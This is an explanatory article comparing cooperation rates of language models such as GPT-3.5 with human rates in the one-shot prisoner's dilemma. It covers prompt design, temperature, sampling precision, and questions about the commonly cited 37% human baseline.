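# Do language models cooperate more than people in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

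## The game and how a language model is made to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to give up a gain to help the other or to keep it. Each player does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both keep than if they both help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two suspects in separate cells, each offered leniency for confessing. Experimenters have had people play the game ever since, and many help the other player even when the two will never meet again.

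Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also play the game when a researcher describes the rules in words and asks for a choice. Since 2023, several studies have compared the models' rates of cooperation with those of human subjects.

Some social scientists would like to use models as stand-ins for human subjects, who must be recruited, scheduled and paid. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, give this as a reason for testing small models that a researcher can run locally. A stand-in is useful only if it behaves as people do, so too much cooperation is as bad as too little. Other users let models act for them, and Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, point out that models increasingly interact with humans and with other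 software agents. For this use, the human cooperation rate is a point of comparison more than a target. An agent that cooperates when its owner would have defected gives up the owner's money, while one that always defects may miss deals that both sides wanted.

### Keep or give

Take two strangers, Aya and Ken, who each hold 100 yen. Each may keep the money or give it up, and the experimenter doubles whatever a player gives, so that the other receives 200. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, used these amounts with Japanese students. Aya and Ken choose at the same time, neither seeing the other's choice. Aya's earnings in yen are:

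| | Aya gives | Aya keeps | Her gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken gives | R = 200 | T = 300 | 100 |
| Ken keeps | S = 0 | P = 100 | 100 |

In the standard notation, T is the temptation payoff for defecting (here, keeping) against a player who cooperates, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The yen amounts meet this condition, with T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0.

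Aya can now reason case by case.

- If Ken gives, she has 200 yen by giving, and 300 by keeping, since she holds on to her own 100 and receives his 200.
- If Ken keeps, she has nothing by giving and 100 by keeping.

Keeping leaves her 100 yen better off whatever Ken does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Ken faces the same numbers and can reason the same way. If both keep, each goes home with 100 yen, although each could have had 200. Mutual keeping is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

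Let a be 1 if Aya gives and 0 if she keeps, and let k be the same for Ken. Aya earns 100(1 − a) + 200k yen. She controls only the first term, which is largest when she keeps. The second term can be larger, but it depends only on Ken's choice. Together they earn 200 + 100(a + k) yen, so each gift costs the giver 100 yen but raises the pair's total by 100 yen.

In this version, keeping gains the same amount whichever choice the other player makes. The gains need not be equal, because the dominance argument depends only on how the payoffs rank. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) begins with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, so defecting gains two points against a cooperator and one against a defector.

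It also requires the payoffs to cover everything the player cares about, and with real people they may not. If Aya is glad that Ken gets 200 yen, or would feel mean for keeping, giving may suit her even though she understands the game. Economists have often read cooperation in the one-shot game as evidence of such motives. Giving is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it can be one, and language models may give simply because they have misread the game.

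### What "one-shot" rules out

In a one-shot game, two players meet only once, so nobody can reward or punish a choice later. If Aya plays Ken, her future partners won't hear what she did, so she has no reputation to protect. She also hasn't seen any of Ken's past behavior that would show whether he tends to cooperate.

In a repeated game, a player who cares only about her own yen can have a good reason to give in the first round, which she doesn't have in the one-shot game. Suppose Aya and Ken play four rounds for the same stakes, and Ken gives in the first round and then copies Aya's previous move, a strategy known as tit for tat. If Aya always keeps, she gets 300 yen in the first round and 100 in each of the other three, for a total of 600. If she always gives, she gets 800. Her best plan is to give three times and keep in the last round, for 900.

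People are more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if they know it will be repeated. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had American undergraduates play one-shot and repeated games for money. Once they had some practice, they cooperated in 10.3% of one-shot games and in 34.6% of the first rounds of games they knew would last four rounds. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed five experiments with 340 subjects, Dal Bó's among them, and found more first-round cooperation in longer games. They attribute much of this to the higher value of cooperating, since extra rounds add to what two cooperators can earn together but don't change the loss from meeting a defector at the start.

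The last round seems a better substitute for a one-shot game because no rounds follow it. In Dal Bó's four-round games, cooperation had fallen to 10.6% by then, almost exactly the one-shot figure. But the players' history can still affect their choices. Aya may keep because Ken cheated her two rounds ago, or give because he never did, and strangers who meet once can have neither motive. So the averages can match even when the choices have different causes. The players must also know that the round is the last. In theory, players who know this should defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real players rarely follow this reasoning all the way.

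Experimenters who want one-shot play but need more than one decision from each person often use stranger matching, in which players meet a new partner each round. In the human data that Gao and Raffo compared with their models, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when the partners changed. But stranger matching only approximates a single meeting, because people still learn about the game from one partner to the next. In one half of Dal Bó's sessions, one-shot cooperation fell from 26.6% with the first partner to 6.7% with the tenth, though only the largest session got that far. A human "one-shot rate" therefore depends a good deal on how many games the person has already played. A model that receives a fresh prompt each time has no earlier games to draw on, so it is closer to a first-time player, except that its training text may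 well have included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

### From a prompt to a cooperation rate

The researcher first picks a model, preferably a dated version. For *Playing games with GPT*, an early comparison with people, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) used a script to query OpenAI's GPT-3.5 between 9 and 20 June 2023. Their published files include the model's answers because rerunning the script will not reproduce them exactly, and OpenAI kept updating the model under the same name.

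The prompt, the text to which the model responds, sets out the rules and the payoffs for each combination of choices. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari split the prompt into a standing instruction that sets a scene, such as a meeting between two chief executives, and a message that gives the payoffs. This lets them change only the framing, meaning the wording and story around the payoffs. When Polachek, Romano and Tonguc tried out a keep-or-give game in *Homo-silicus* (2025), the models did not correctly work out the payoffs from the rules, so the researchers added the full list of outcomes. They note that studies with people do not report whether the subjects worked out the payoffs.

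Many prompts also assign the model a role, which affects what the experiment measures. Polachek and colleagues cast it as a university student, to match the people in the experiment they were copying. Gao and Raffo describe it as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and instruct it to choose only to maximise its total points. Pal and colleagues give it no human role and mention only an interaction with "another agent". The first two designs are the most relevant to using models as stand-ins for human subjects, because they require the model to imitate a person. The third is more informative for someone about to give a model a purchasing budget, since an agent at work will not usually be told to act as a student.

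Researchers mostly avoid calling the options "cooperate" and "defect". A model's training text probably includes the prisoner's dilemma many times, and the familiar words could prompt a textbook answer. Pal and colleagues use the letters L and R instead, and Gao and Raffo use blue and yellow. The precaution is older than language models. Dal Bó also used neutral letters with his human subjects.

The form of the answer also matters, because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the text so far. Any argument it writes out before the choice can therefore alter the choice. Most of these prompts demand a single character and no explanation, which makes thousands of replies easy to count but leaves no room for written reasoning. Lorè and Heydari instead capped the reply at 50 tokens for the OpenAI models and 8 for Meta's LLaMa-2. In *GPT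 in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had GPT-4 give its reasoning along with its choice.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Usually, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, lower values increase the differences between them, and higher values reduce them. For two possible answers, the odds at temperature τ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/τ. For example, if a model assigns 60% to "give" and 40% to "keep" at a temperature of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 2.25 to 1, and the model answers "give" 69% of the time. At 2 it answers "give" 55% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's cooperation rate approaches 100%, because it almost always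 gives the likelier answer.

Studies have no standard temperature setting. Lorè and Heydari chose 0.8, partly because it resembled the default in chat applications and partly because a low value would hide that the model is probabilistic. Polachek and colleagues used the default for their main results and ran a check at zero. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic. The same model can cooperate at rather different rates under these choices, so a figure such as 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

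With the prompt and settings fixed, the researcher sends the query repeatedly, each time as a new conversation with no memory of the others. Pal and colleagues asked for each decision 50 times, Lorè and Heydari ran each combination of game and scene 300 times, and Polachek and colleagues queried 400 simulated subjects per model for each of two wordings. More answers give a more precise estimate of the cooperation rate. If the true rate is one half, 50 answers estimate it to within about 14 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and 400 answers to within about 5. The estimate applies only to one model's response to one prompt at one temperature, and sending more queries would not show how the model responds to a different wording.

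Some replies are unusable because the model writes a sentence or names an option that does not exist. Polachek and colleagues dropped these replies, while Gao and Raffo discarded them and repeated the prompt until the model gave a valid letter. The cooperation rate is the share of valid choices that are cooperative. If 390 of 400 replies are usable and 195 of those are "give", the rate is 50%. Excluding unusable replies is harmless when there are few of them, but when they are common it could bias the result, since a model might fail to answer more often in runs where it would otherwise have chosen "keep".

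Dal Bó recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and ran laboratory sessions with groups of 30 to 60. They played anonymously through computer terminals for about an hour. No one met the same partner in more than one match, and he arranged the pairings so that a student's choices could not influence, even indirectly, the people that student would meet later. Students earned a dollar for every 200 points, plus five dollars for turning up, and left with an average of $18.94 in cash. Each choice involved a small amount of real money. In one version of the game, defecting against a defector gained 12.5 cents. Gao and Raffo leave out the conversion into money, reasoning that a model needs no incentive to play. The model therefore receives nothing for the points in its prompt.

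Cooperation rates for people and for models also measure different things. A rate of 50% among people may mean that half of them nearly always cooperate and the other half almost never do. For a model, it means that one program, given the same prompt each time, is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It is debatable whether these repeated samples should be called subjects.

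## How often people cooperate in one-shot games

At least two papers on language models use 37% as the human cooperation rate. Brookins and DeBacker compared it with a rate of about 65% for GPT-3.5. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared it with the rates of 25 models, which ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model that cooperates 45% of the time would be more cooperative than people by this standard, but less cooperative than the online workers in one recent experiment, who cooperated about 55% of the time.

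### The origin of the 37%

Affonso's source for the figure is *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study that pools the results of earlier experiments. It covers 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, who came from six countries according to Mengel's summary for LSE Business Review. Mengel wanted to explain why cooperation differs from game to game, and neither her abstract nor her summary gives an average cooperation rate.

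Brookins and DeBacker's abstract gives no source for the 37%. Their paper's reference list on RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, includes the re-analysis by Embrey and colleagues but not Mengel's article, though such lists can be incomplete. Mengel's article may be the source for both papers, but only Affonso's citation points to it.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reproduced Mengel's results in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. In those results, 0.370 is the constant in a regression, the starting value before the formula adjusts for a game's payoffs, and not the average cooperation rate.

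Even a correct average would mix beginners with practised players, because Mengel's one-shot category of 73 games includes games with stranger matching. Practised players may cooperate much less, as in Dal Bó's sessions. Another problem with Affonso's comparison is that the models' rates come from ten different cooperation games, most of them played for ten rounds with the same opponent, while the 37% is meant to describe one-shot play.

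### How payoffs change the rate

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied 348 people in 12 classroom sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each person played once, for real money. The only payoff that differed between sessions was R, the reward for mutual cooperation. T was always 7 dollars, P was 2 and S was 1.

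| R (dollars) | Cooperation index K | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 60% |

Defection was the dominant strategy in all four games, yet the rate more than doubled as R rose from 3 to 6 dollars.

The index K in the table goes back to Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1967:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The top of the fraction is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. The bottom is the distance between the best and the worst payoff in the game. K always lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the payoffs favour cooperation more. Here it is for three sets of payoffs:

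- For Aya and Ken's game, with T, R, P and S of 300, 200, 100 and 0 yen, K = (200 − 100) / (300 − 0) = 0.33.
- For 5, 3, 1 and 0, K = (3 − 1) / (5 − 0) = 0.40.
- For 4, 3, 1 and 0, K = (3 − 1) / (4 − 0) = 0.50.

The last of these is Aya and Ken's game with a higher multiplier. Each player starts with one point, and the experimenter triples whatever a player gives. If both give, each ends with 3. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the keeper with 4. If both keep, each ends with 1. In any keep-or-give game where the experimenter multiplies gifts by m, K equals (m − 1) / (m + 1), so K is 0.33 when gifts are doubled and 0.50 when they are tripled.

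K is convenient because it reduces four payoffs to one number, but it loses information in doing so. Gächter and colleagues point to several studies in which people cooperated at different rates in games with the same K. Mengel's analysis keeps three features of the payoffs apart:

- Risk, (P − S) / P, is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. For Aya it is 1, because she would lose all of her 100 yen.
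- Temptation, (T − R) / T, compares what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator with what she gets by cooperating. For Aya it is 0.33.
- Efficiency, (R − P) / R, measures how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. For Aya it is 0.50.

Mengel found that risk best explained the differences between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. In the summary for LSE, she interprets this to mean that people who defect in one-shot games are mostly worried about being exploited, and that greed matters less.

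Gächter and colleagues doubt this because the result depends on which games are included. Seven of the 73 were not strict prisoner's dilemmas. In some of them P equalled S, so a player facing a defector earned the same by cooperating as by defecting. When Gächter and colleagues removed these seven, the estimated effect of risk fell by almost half. They then also required 2R to be greater than T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. That left 36 games, and the effect of risk nearly vanished, though a real effect could easily go undetected in so few games. Two of the four games that Charness and colleagues used would fail the second requirement. In both, a cooperator and a defector earn 8 dollars in total, while two cooperators earn 6 dollars when R is 3 dollars and 8 when R is 4.

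Gächter and colleagues obtained better evidence by running a new experiment in which they could choose the payoffs. They designed eight games, covering every combination of high and low risk, temptation and efficiency. They registered the experiment in advance and recruited 1,609 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker played one game once. The cooperation rate ranged from 47% to 64% across the games and averaged about 55%. It was about 59% in the four high-efficiency games and 52% in the four low-efficiency games. Neither risk nor temptation had a clear effect.

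This fits the rates that Charness and colleagues found, but their design can't show that efficiency was the cause, because raising R both makes mutual cooperation more valuable and reduces the gain from defecting against a cooperator. In their Santa Barbara experiment, the cooperation rate rose by 37 percentage points as K went from 0.17 to 0.67, while the same increase in K goes with a rise of only about 15 points in the pooled data of Gächter and colleagues.

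### Different people, same payoffs

Before the large experiment, Gächter and colleagues gave all eight games to 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 Mechanical Turk workers. On average, the students cooperated in 2.96 of the eight games (37%) and the workers in 3.91 (49%). The students' average happens to match the figure in the papers on models, but their cooperation rate ranged from 28% to 49% depending on the game.

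In the game with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 90 (K = 0.42), 36% of the students cooperated, compared with 47% of the workers who played all eight games and 59% of the workers who played only one. The rates differed this much even though the payoffs were identical and the instructions nearly so.

Students and workers both played online, so the gap between them isn't a difference between laboratory and online play. Gächter and colleagues expected the gap because earlier studies had found that older people tend to cooperate more than younger people. Dropout could also explain some of it. During the experiment, 24% of the workers dropped out, compared with 2% of the students, and the workers who finished may have been more patient or more obliging than those who left.

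In Mengel's data, women and men cooperated equally on average, but women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high. A comparison of two groups in a single game could therefore show either group cooperating more, depending on the game's risk.

Workers who played once cooperated more than workers who played eight games, and experience may be part of the reason. Dal Bó's students cooperated less as they met more partners, but they saw the result of each game, so some may have stopped cooperating because a partner had defected. Nobody in Nottingham or on Mechanical Turk saw results until the end, yet cooperation still declined somewhat over the eight games. Thinking about the game repeatedly may be enough to make some people defect.

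People's experience with earlier studies can also affect how much they cooperate. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) had 308 Mechanical Turk workers play a version in which they could give any part of ten cents, and the experimenters multiplied the gift by between 2 and 10. Those who had taken part in more economic games gave less. So regular online participants may cooperate less than newcomers from the same site.

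In the same experiment, about 52% of the workers gave everything, 22% gave nothing and 19% gave exactly half. Some of those who gave half explained that they wanted to be fair, although giving half did not generally make the two players' earnings equal. Others called it a compromise between generosity and self-interest. In the usual game, these people would have had to either cooperate or defect, so the results would have hidden their preference for a middle option, and the cooperation rate would have depended on which they chose.

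Across the eight games, 25% of the Nottingham students always defected, 8% always cooperated and 67% did some of each. Most students' choices therefore depended on the particular game, or were perhaps partly random. About three in ten cooperated in at least one low-efficiency game but defected in the high-efficiency game that was otherwise the same, which is hard to explain as a considered response to the payoffs.

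The cooperation rate also depends on whose answers researchers count. Gächter and colleagues let people choose only after they had correctly answered eight questions about the payoffs of each game. Capraro and colleagues turned away anyone who made a mistake. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, did the same in their online experiments, and only 447 of 902 people remained in the first one. These rates therefore describe people who have shown that they understand the payoffs, which a model that replies to a prompt with a single letter has not done.

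Cooperation rates in groups outside universities and online marketplaces can be even further from 37%. In *Quantitative account of social interactions in a mental health care ecosystem*, Cigarini, Vicens and colleagues (2018) ran a one-shot game with people who had mental health conditions, their caregivers, relatives and friends. Overall, 61% of choices were cooperative, with rates of 72% among caregivers, 71% among people with anxiety and 33% among relatives who were not caregivers. The rate for relatives has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which would correspond to only about nine people, so the real difference may be smaller. Participants sat in groups of six and knew that their partner was one of the others, but not which one, so they were not quite strangers in the way Dal Bó's students were.

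Two other groups, from a study by Khadjavi and Lange (2013), played for payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 1. *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014), a paper on predicting cooperation, lists their cooperation rates as 37% and 55%. K is 0.50 for both groups, so it can't explain the 18-point difference.

### What players expect, and what they have at stake

Many people seem willing to cooperate if they think their partner will, even though defection is the dominant strategy. In the mental health study, about seven in ten cooperators expected their partner to cooperate, and this group made up 44% of all participants. Among the 1,609 workers, Gächter and colleagues estimate that someone certain their partner would cooperate was 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than someone certain their partner would defect, with the payoffs held equal.

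People's guesses about how often others cooperate may follow from their own choices. Someone who has just cooperated may assume that others are like her, or may want to justify what she did. Charness and colleagues asked players to guess only after they had chosen, and paid three dollars for a guess within five points of the true rate, so their players could have reasoned this way. But they also asked 199 people who had never played, and these people too expected more cooperation when R was higher. People apparently understand how payoffs affect others, so payoffs can also affect the cooperation rate indirectly, by changing what people expect others to do.

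Charness and colleagues also found that people with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. If people cooperated in the one-shot game mainly because they misunderstood it, those with higher cognitive skills would probably cooperate less.

The labels on the options can also change what players expect. Gächter and colleagues called the two options A and B and randomly varied which one meant cooperation. Most workers in the large experiment appear to have expected their partner to pick A, whatever the payoffs were. Randomizing the labels keeps this from systematically raising or lowering the average cooperation rate. In a study that always gave cooperation the same letter, some of the measured cooperation could reflect a preference for that letter.

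People's choices also depend on whether the payoffs are gains or losses. One of Kuper-Smith and Korn's experiments used payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Subtracting 2.5 from each gives 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5. K is still 0.40, and a player still gains as much by defecting. But the player now loses money by cooperating with a defector, and can avoid any loss by defecting. Kuper-Smith and Korn shifted payoffs in this way and found that people defected more when defecting let them avoid a loss. The choices in their one-shot games were hypothetical, but they found the same tendency in repeated games played for money.

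The evidence on stake size is weaker. Capraro and colleagues gave each player ten cents, Charness and colleagues offered up to seven dollars, and Kuper-Smith and Korn paid nothing for one-shot choices. These experiments differ in so many other ways that we can't isolate the effect of money by comparing their cooperation rates. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies in which larger stakes made little difference, but those studies used other games.

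On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists play for large sums. Each chooses to split or steal the jackpot. If both split, each gets half, and if only one steals, that player takes everything. Darai and Grätz (2010) found that 54.5% chose to split, and that players cooperated less when the jackpot was larger. The game isn't a strict prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner steals gets nothing either way, so the payoff for mutual defection (P) equals the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S). Mengel attributes the high rate of cooperation to this lack of risk in cooperating.

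The finalists also have about 30 seconds to talk before they choose, which alone could raise the cooperation rate considerably. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) is a meta-analysis of how communication affects cooperation. A later meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect in psychology. The effect was larger, at 1.21 standard deviations, when people talked face to face. Human rates from experiments with conversation are therefore a poor baseline for a model that receives only the rules and the payoffs.

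### One baseline for three matrices

A researcher who has tested a model on the three sets of payoffs for which K was worked out above can compare its results with the human cooperation rates that Charness and colleagues found at the same values of K. They had no game with a K of 0.40, but linear interpolation between the neighbouring games gives a rate of about 41%.

Another approach is to use Mengel's regression on all 73 games:

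predicted rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × risk + 0.003 × temptation + 0.291 × efficiency

For Aya and Ken's game, this comes to 0.370 − 0.255 × 1 + 0.003 × 0.33 + 0.291 × 0.50, or about 26%. Risk is 1 in all three games because S is zero.

| T, R, P, S | K | From the rates of Charness and colleagues | From Mengel's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 200, 100, 0 | 0.33 | 34% | 26% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 41% | 31% |
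| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |

Both columns are rough estimates. The first is based on students at one campus and on the assumption that K captures everything important about the payoffs. The second comes from a formula that accounts for only about a third of the variation between games, and Gächter and colleagues have questioned its largest term. Still, 37% is too high for the first game by both estimates. For the third game, it is 14 points too low by one estimate and 6 points too high by the other.

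Whether a model looks more cooperative than people can depend on the human baseline. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, Phi, a small Microsoft model, cooperated in 50% of rounds with changing partners, far above the 28.5% for the people in their comparison. But Phi's rate is close to the 51% that Charness and colleagues found when R was 5 dollars, and below the 61% in the mental health study. Having people and models play for the same payoffs under the same rules removes one source of error, but the result will still depend on which people the researcher recruits and how often they have played before.

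## GPT-3.5 against the laboratory average: Brookins and DeBacker

In June 2023, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker of the University of South Carolina tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to learn its preferences about fairness and cooperation. They had it play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with their human baseline of 37%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a paper on people who play repeated games with an AI partner, lists the study as early evidence of how language models behave in games.

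### What the model read

Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, a review article, reproduce the prompt. It offers two options, A and B, and lists what each player earns in euros for every combination of choices. Lu and colleagues print letters where the amounts would go:

| The model's earnings | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
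|---|---|---|
| Model chooses A | a | b |
| Model chooses B | c | d |

If c > a > d > b, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which A means cooperation, and a, b, c and d correspond to R, S, T and P. Brookins and DeBacker then tell the model that the players choose simultaneously, and ask it to "pretend that you are a human in this single-shot game" and answer A or B without giving its reasoning.

The instruction to pretend makes the answers harder to interpret. Brookins and DeBacker wanted to learn the model's own preferences, but a model that follows the instruction will choose as it predicts a person would. A high cooperation rate could then come from the model's own inclination to cooperate or from overestimating how often people cooperate, and the answers would look the same.

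Part of the 65% could also come from a bias towards the letter A, or towards whichever option comes first. Randomly varying which letter means cooperation, as Gächter and colleagues did with people, would rule this out.

The ban on reasoning may matter too. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) found that a small Llama model chose almost at random when asked for only a label. Random choice gives about 50% cooperation, so a model that doesn't follow the game will look more cooperative than people if the human baseline is 37%. Randomness alone wouldn't bring GPT-3.5 up to 65%, but it could with a bias towards A.

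### Replies without a choice

Lu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave no clear answer in about 28% of its replies. Brookins and DeBacker attribute this to a tendency of such systems to avoid definite answers when choices are complex.

With 28% of replies unclear, a lot of data is missing. Lu and colleagues give the cooperation rate more exactly as 65.4%. If this is the share of clear answers, as is usual, then out of 1,000 replies, 720 would be clear and 471 of those cooperative. If all 280 unclear replies were really defections, the true rate would be 47%. If they were all cooperative, it would be 75%.

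Even the lower figure is above 37%, so the unclear replies can't account for the whole gap. But they could shrink it from 28 points to 10 if GPT-3.5 hedged mainly when it leaned towards defecting. Brookins and DeBacker could have tested for this by repeating the question after each unclear reply, or by checking the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters.

### How precise is the 65%?

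For a cooperation rate p based on n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 400 clear answers and a rate of 65%:

- standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points
- margin = 1.96 × 2.4 = 4.7 points
- interval = 60.3% to 69.7%

The example is close to an estimate from the study's own numbers. Torres-Carballo, Sandoval-Sánchez and Martínez-Rojas (2026), in *Comportamiento altruista de la inteligencia artificial generativa*, repeated the dictator game with a later version of GPT-3.5, running it 500 times as in the original study. If Brookins and DeBacker also ran the prisoner's dilemma 500 times, and 28% of the replies were unclear, they had 360 clear answers. The interval for a rate of 65.4% is then 60.5% to 70.3%.

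Random variation in the model's answers therefore doesn't plausibly explain the gap. Even with only 20 answers, the interval would run from 44% to 86%, which excludes 37%. The hundreds of further queries made the estimate more precise but added little to the comparison with people.

The interval reflects only the variation between repeats of the same prompt, given to the same version of the model at the same temperature. Cera Palatsi and colleagues point out that each model in effect acts as a single subject. Asking GPT-3.5 the same question 400 times is a bit like asking one student 400 times, with her memory wiped in between. That would give a very good estimate of how often she cooperates, but hardly any evidence about other students.

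Changing the temperature alone could move the rate well outside the interval. Torres-Carballo and colleagues, who kept the original settings for the dictator game, used a temperature of 1 and assigned the model the role of an undergraduate student. If the prisoner's dilemma runs also used a temperature of 1, with a single set of payoffs, the same prompt would produce a cooperation rate of 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and 58% at 2.

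An average also doesn't show how the choices are distributed. If Brookins and DeBacker averaged over several sets of payoffs, GPT-3.5 may have cooperated about two-thirds of the time under each set, or it may have always cooperated under about two-thirds of the sets and never under the rest. In the second case, repeating a query would add no information because the answer would never change. The uncertainty would then depend on how many sets of payoffs they tried, and the interval above would be much too narrow.

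### The people behind the 37%

Brookins and DeBacker probably took the human figure from Mengel's meta-study, since Lu and colleagues cite it for that figure, but 0.370 is the constant in her regression for one-shot games. Taken literally, the constant is the predicted cooperation rate when risk, temptation and efficiency are all zero. This requires S = P, T = R and R = P respectively, which makes all four payoffs equal, so the players' choices don't affect what they receive.

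Whatever its exact origin, the 37% laboratory average comes from many games with different payoffs, so the participants can't all have faced the amounts in GPT-3.5's prompt.

Mengel's formula gives a rough check on whether the payoffs could explain the gap. In a prisoner's dilemma with no negative payoffs, efficiency is always below 1 and risk is always above 0, so the highest rate the formula can predict is just under 0.370 + 0.003 + 0.291, or about 66%. The prediction comes close to that only if mutual cooperation pays many times more than mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector pays only slightly less than mutual defection. For example, the formula predicts 61% when R, P and S are 10, 1 and 0.90 euros, but 31% with the more ordinary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

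So the formula predicts that people would cooperate less than GPT-3.5 did with almost any payoffs Brookins and DeBacker might have chosen. The size of the difference is much less certain. It would be 34 points with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but only about 4 in the lopsided example.

The comparison also depends on which people GPT-3.5 is compared with. It cooperated far more often than the Nottingham students did in any of the eight games that Gächter and colleagues designed, but only about as often as the Mechanical Turk workers did in the most cooperative of those games.

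### "Replicates human tendencies"

Brookins and DeBacker conclude in their abstract that GPT-3.5 "replicates human tendencies towards fairness and cooperation", but a few lines later they report that it cooperates much more than people do. These are compatible only if "replicates" means that the model, like people, often passes up the choice with the highest payoff for itself.

This is true, but the standard is very low. A model that cooperated 10% of the time would meet it, as would one that cooperated 95% of the time. Choosing by coin flip would also meet it, and the resulting 50% cooperation rate would be closer to the human rate of 37% than GPT-3.5's was.

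The 28-point gap means the model failed as a stand-in for human subjects, even though the prompt asked it to imitate a human. The model cooperated 65% of the time and people only 37%, so a researcher who used the model's usual answer to predict the usual human choice would have predicted cooperation when most people defect.

The dictator game gives a fuller picture, because the model could give any amount from 0 to 10 euros. About 70% of its answers gave away exactly half, according to Torres-Carballo and colleagues, and most of the others gave 4 euros. Many people also give half, but many others give nothing, which GPT-3.5 never did. The model may likewise cooperate more than people in the prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't reproduce the behavior of those who always defect, who made up a quarter of the Nottingham students. A choice between two letters can't confirm this, because different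 mixtures of motives could produce the same 65% cooperation rate.

A better test of the claim would be whether GPT-3.5 cooperates more as the reward for mutual cooperation rises, as people did in the classroom experiment by Charness and colleagues. The overall average doesn't show whether it does. If GPT-3.5 cooperated too much at every reward but showed the same rise, a researcher could correct for the excess, but if it cooperated 65% of the time whatever the reward, it would be useless for studying payoffs.

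Polachek and colleagues later judged GPT-3.5 and two other models less favourably. In the subtitle of their 2024 discussion paper, they call such models "Not (Yet) a Good Imitator" of either real people or the selfish, calculating person assumed in economic theory.

### Would a later version do the same?

Anyone can recompute the study's tables exactly from the answers that Brookins and DeBacker published. Repeating the experiment is harder, because it isn't certain which version of GPT-3.5 they tested. They queried the model under its general name, gpt-3.5-turbo, and refer readers who want a fixed version to the snapshot of 13 June 2023. That date falls in the middle of their queries, which ran from 9 to 20 June. Torres-Carballo and colleagues identify the version as the one released on 1 March 2023. If they are right, readers who use the June snapshot will test a different model from the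 one that produced the data.

In September 2024, Torres-Carballo and colleagues reran the dictator game on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, with the original wording, role and temperature. The model had become less generous. Only 11% of its answers gave away half, compared with about 70% in the original, and the most common gift was now 4 euros. The average gift was 3.72 euros out of 10, still above the human average of 3.03 from a meta-study. The difference between the versions was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The confidence interval for the new average is only about 0.07 euros either way, but a narrow interval for one version doesn't mean that the next version will behave similarly.

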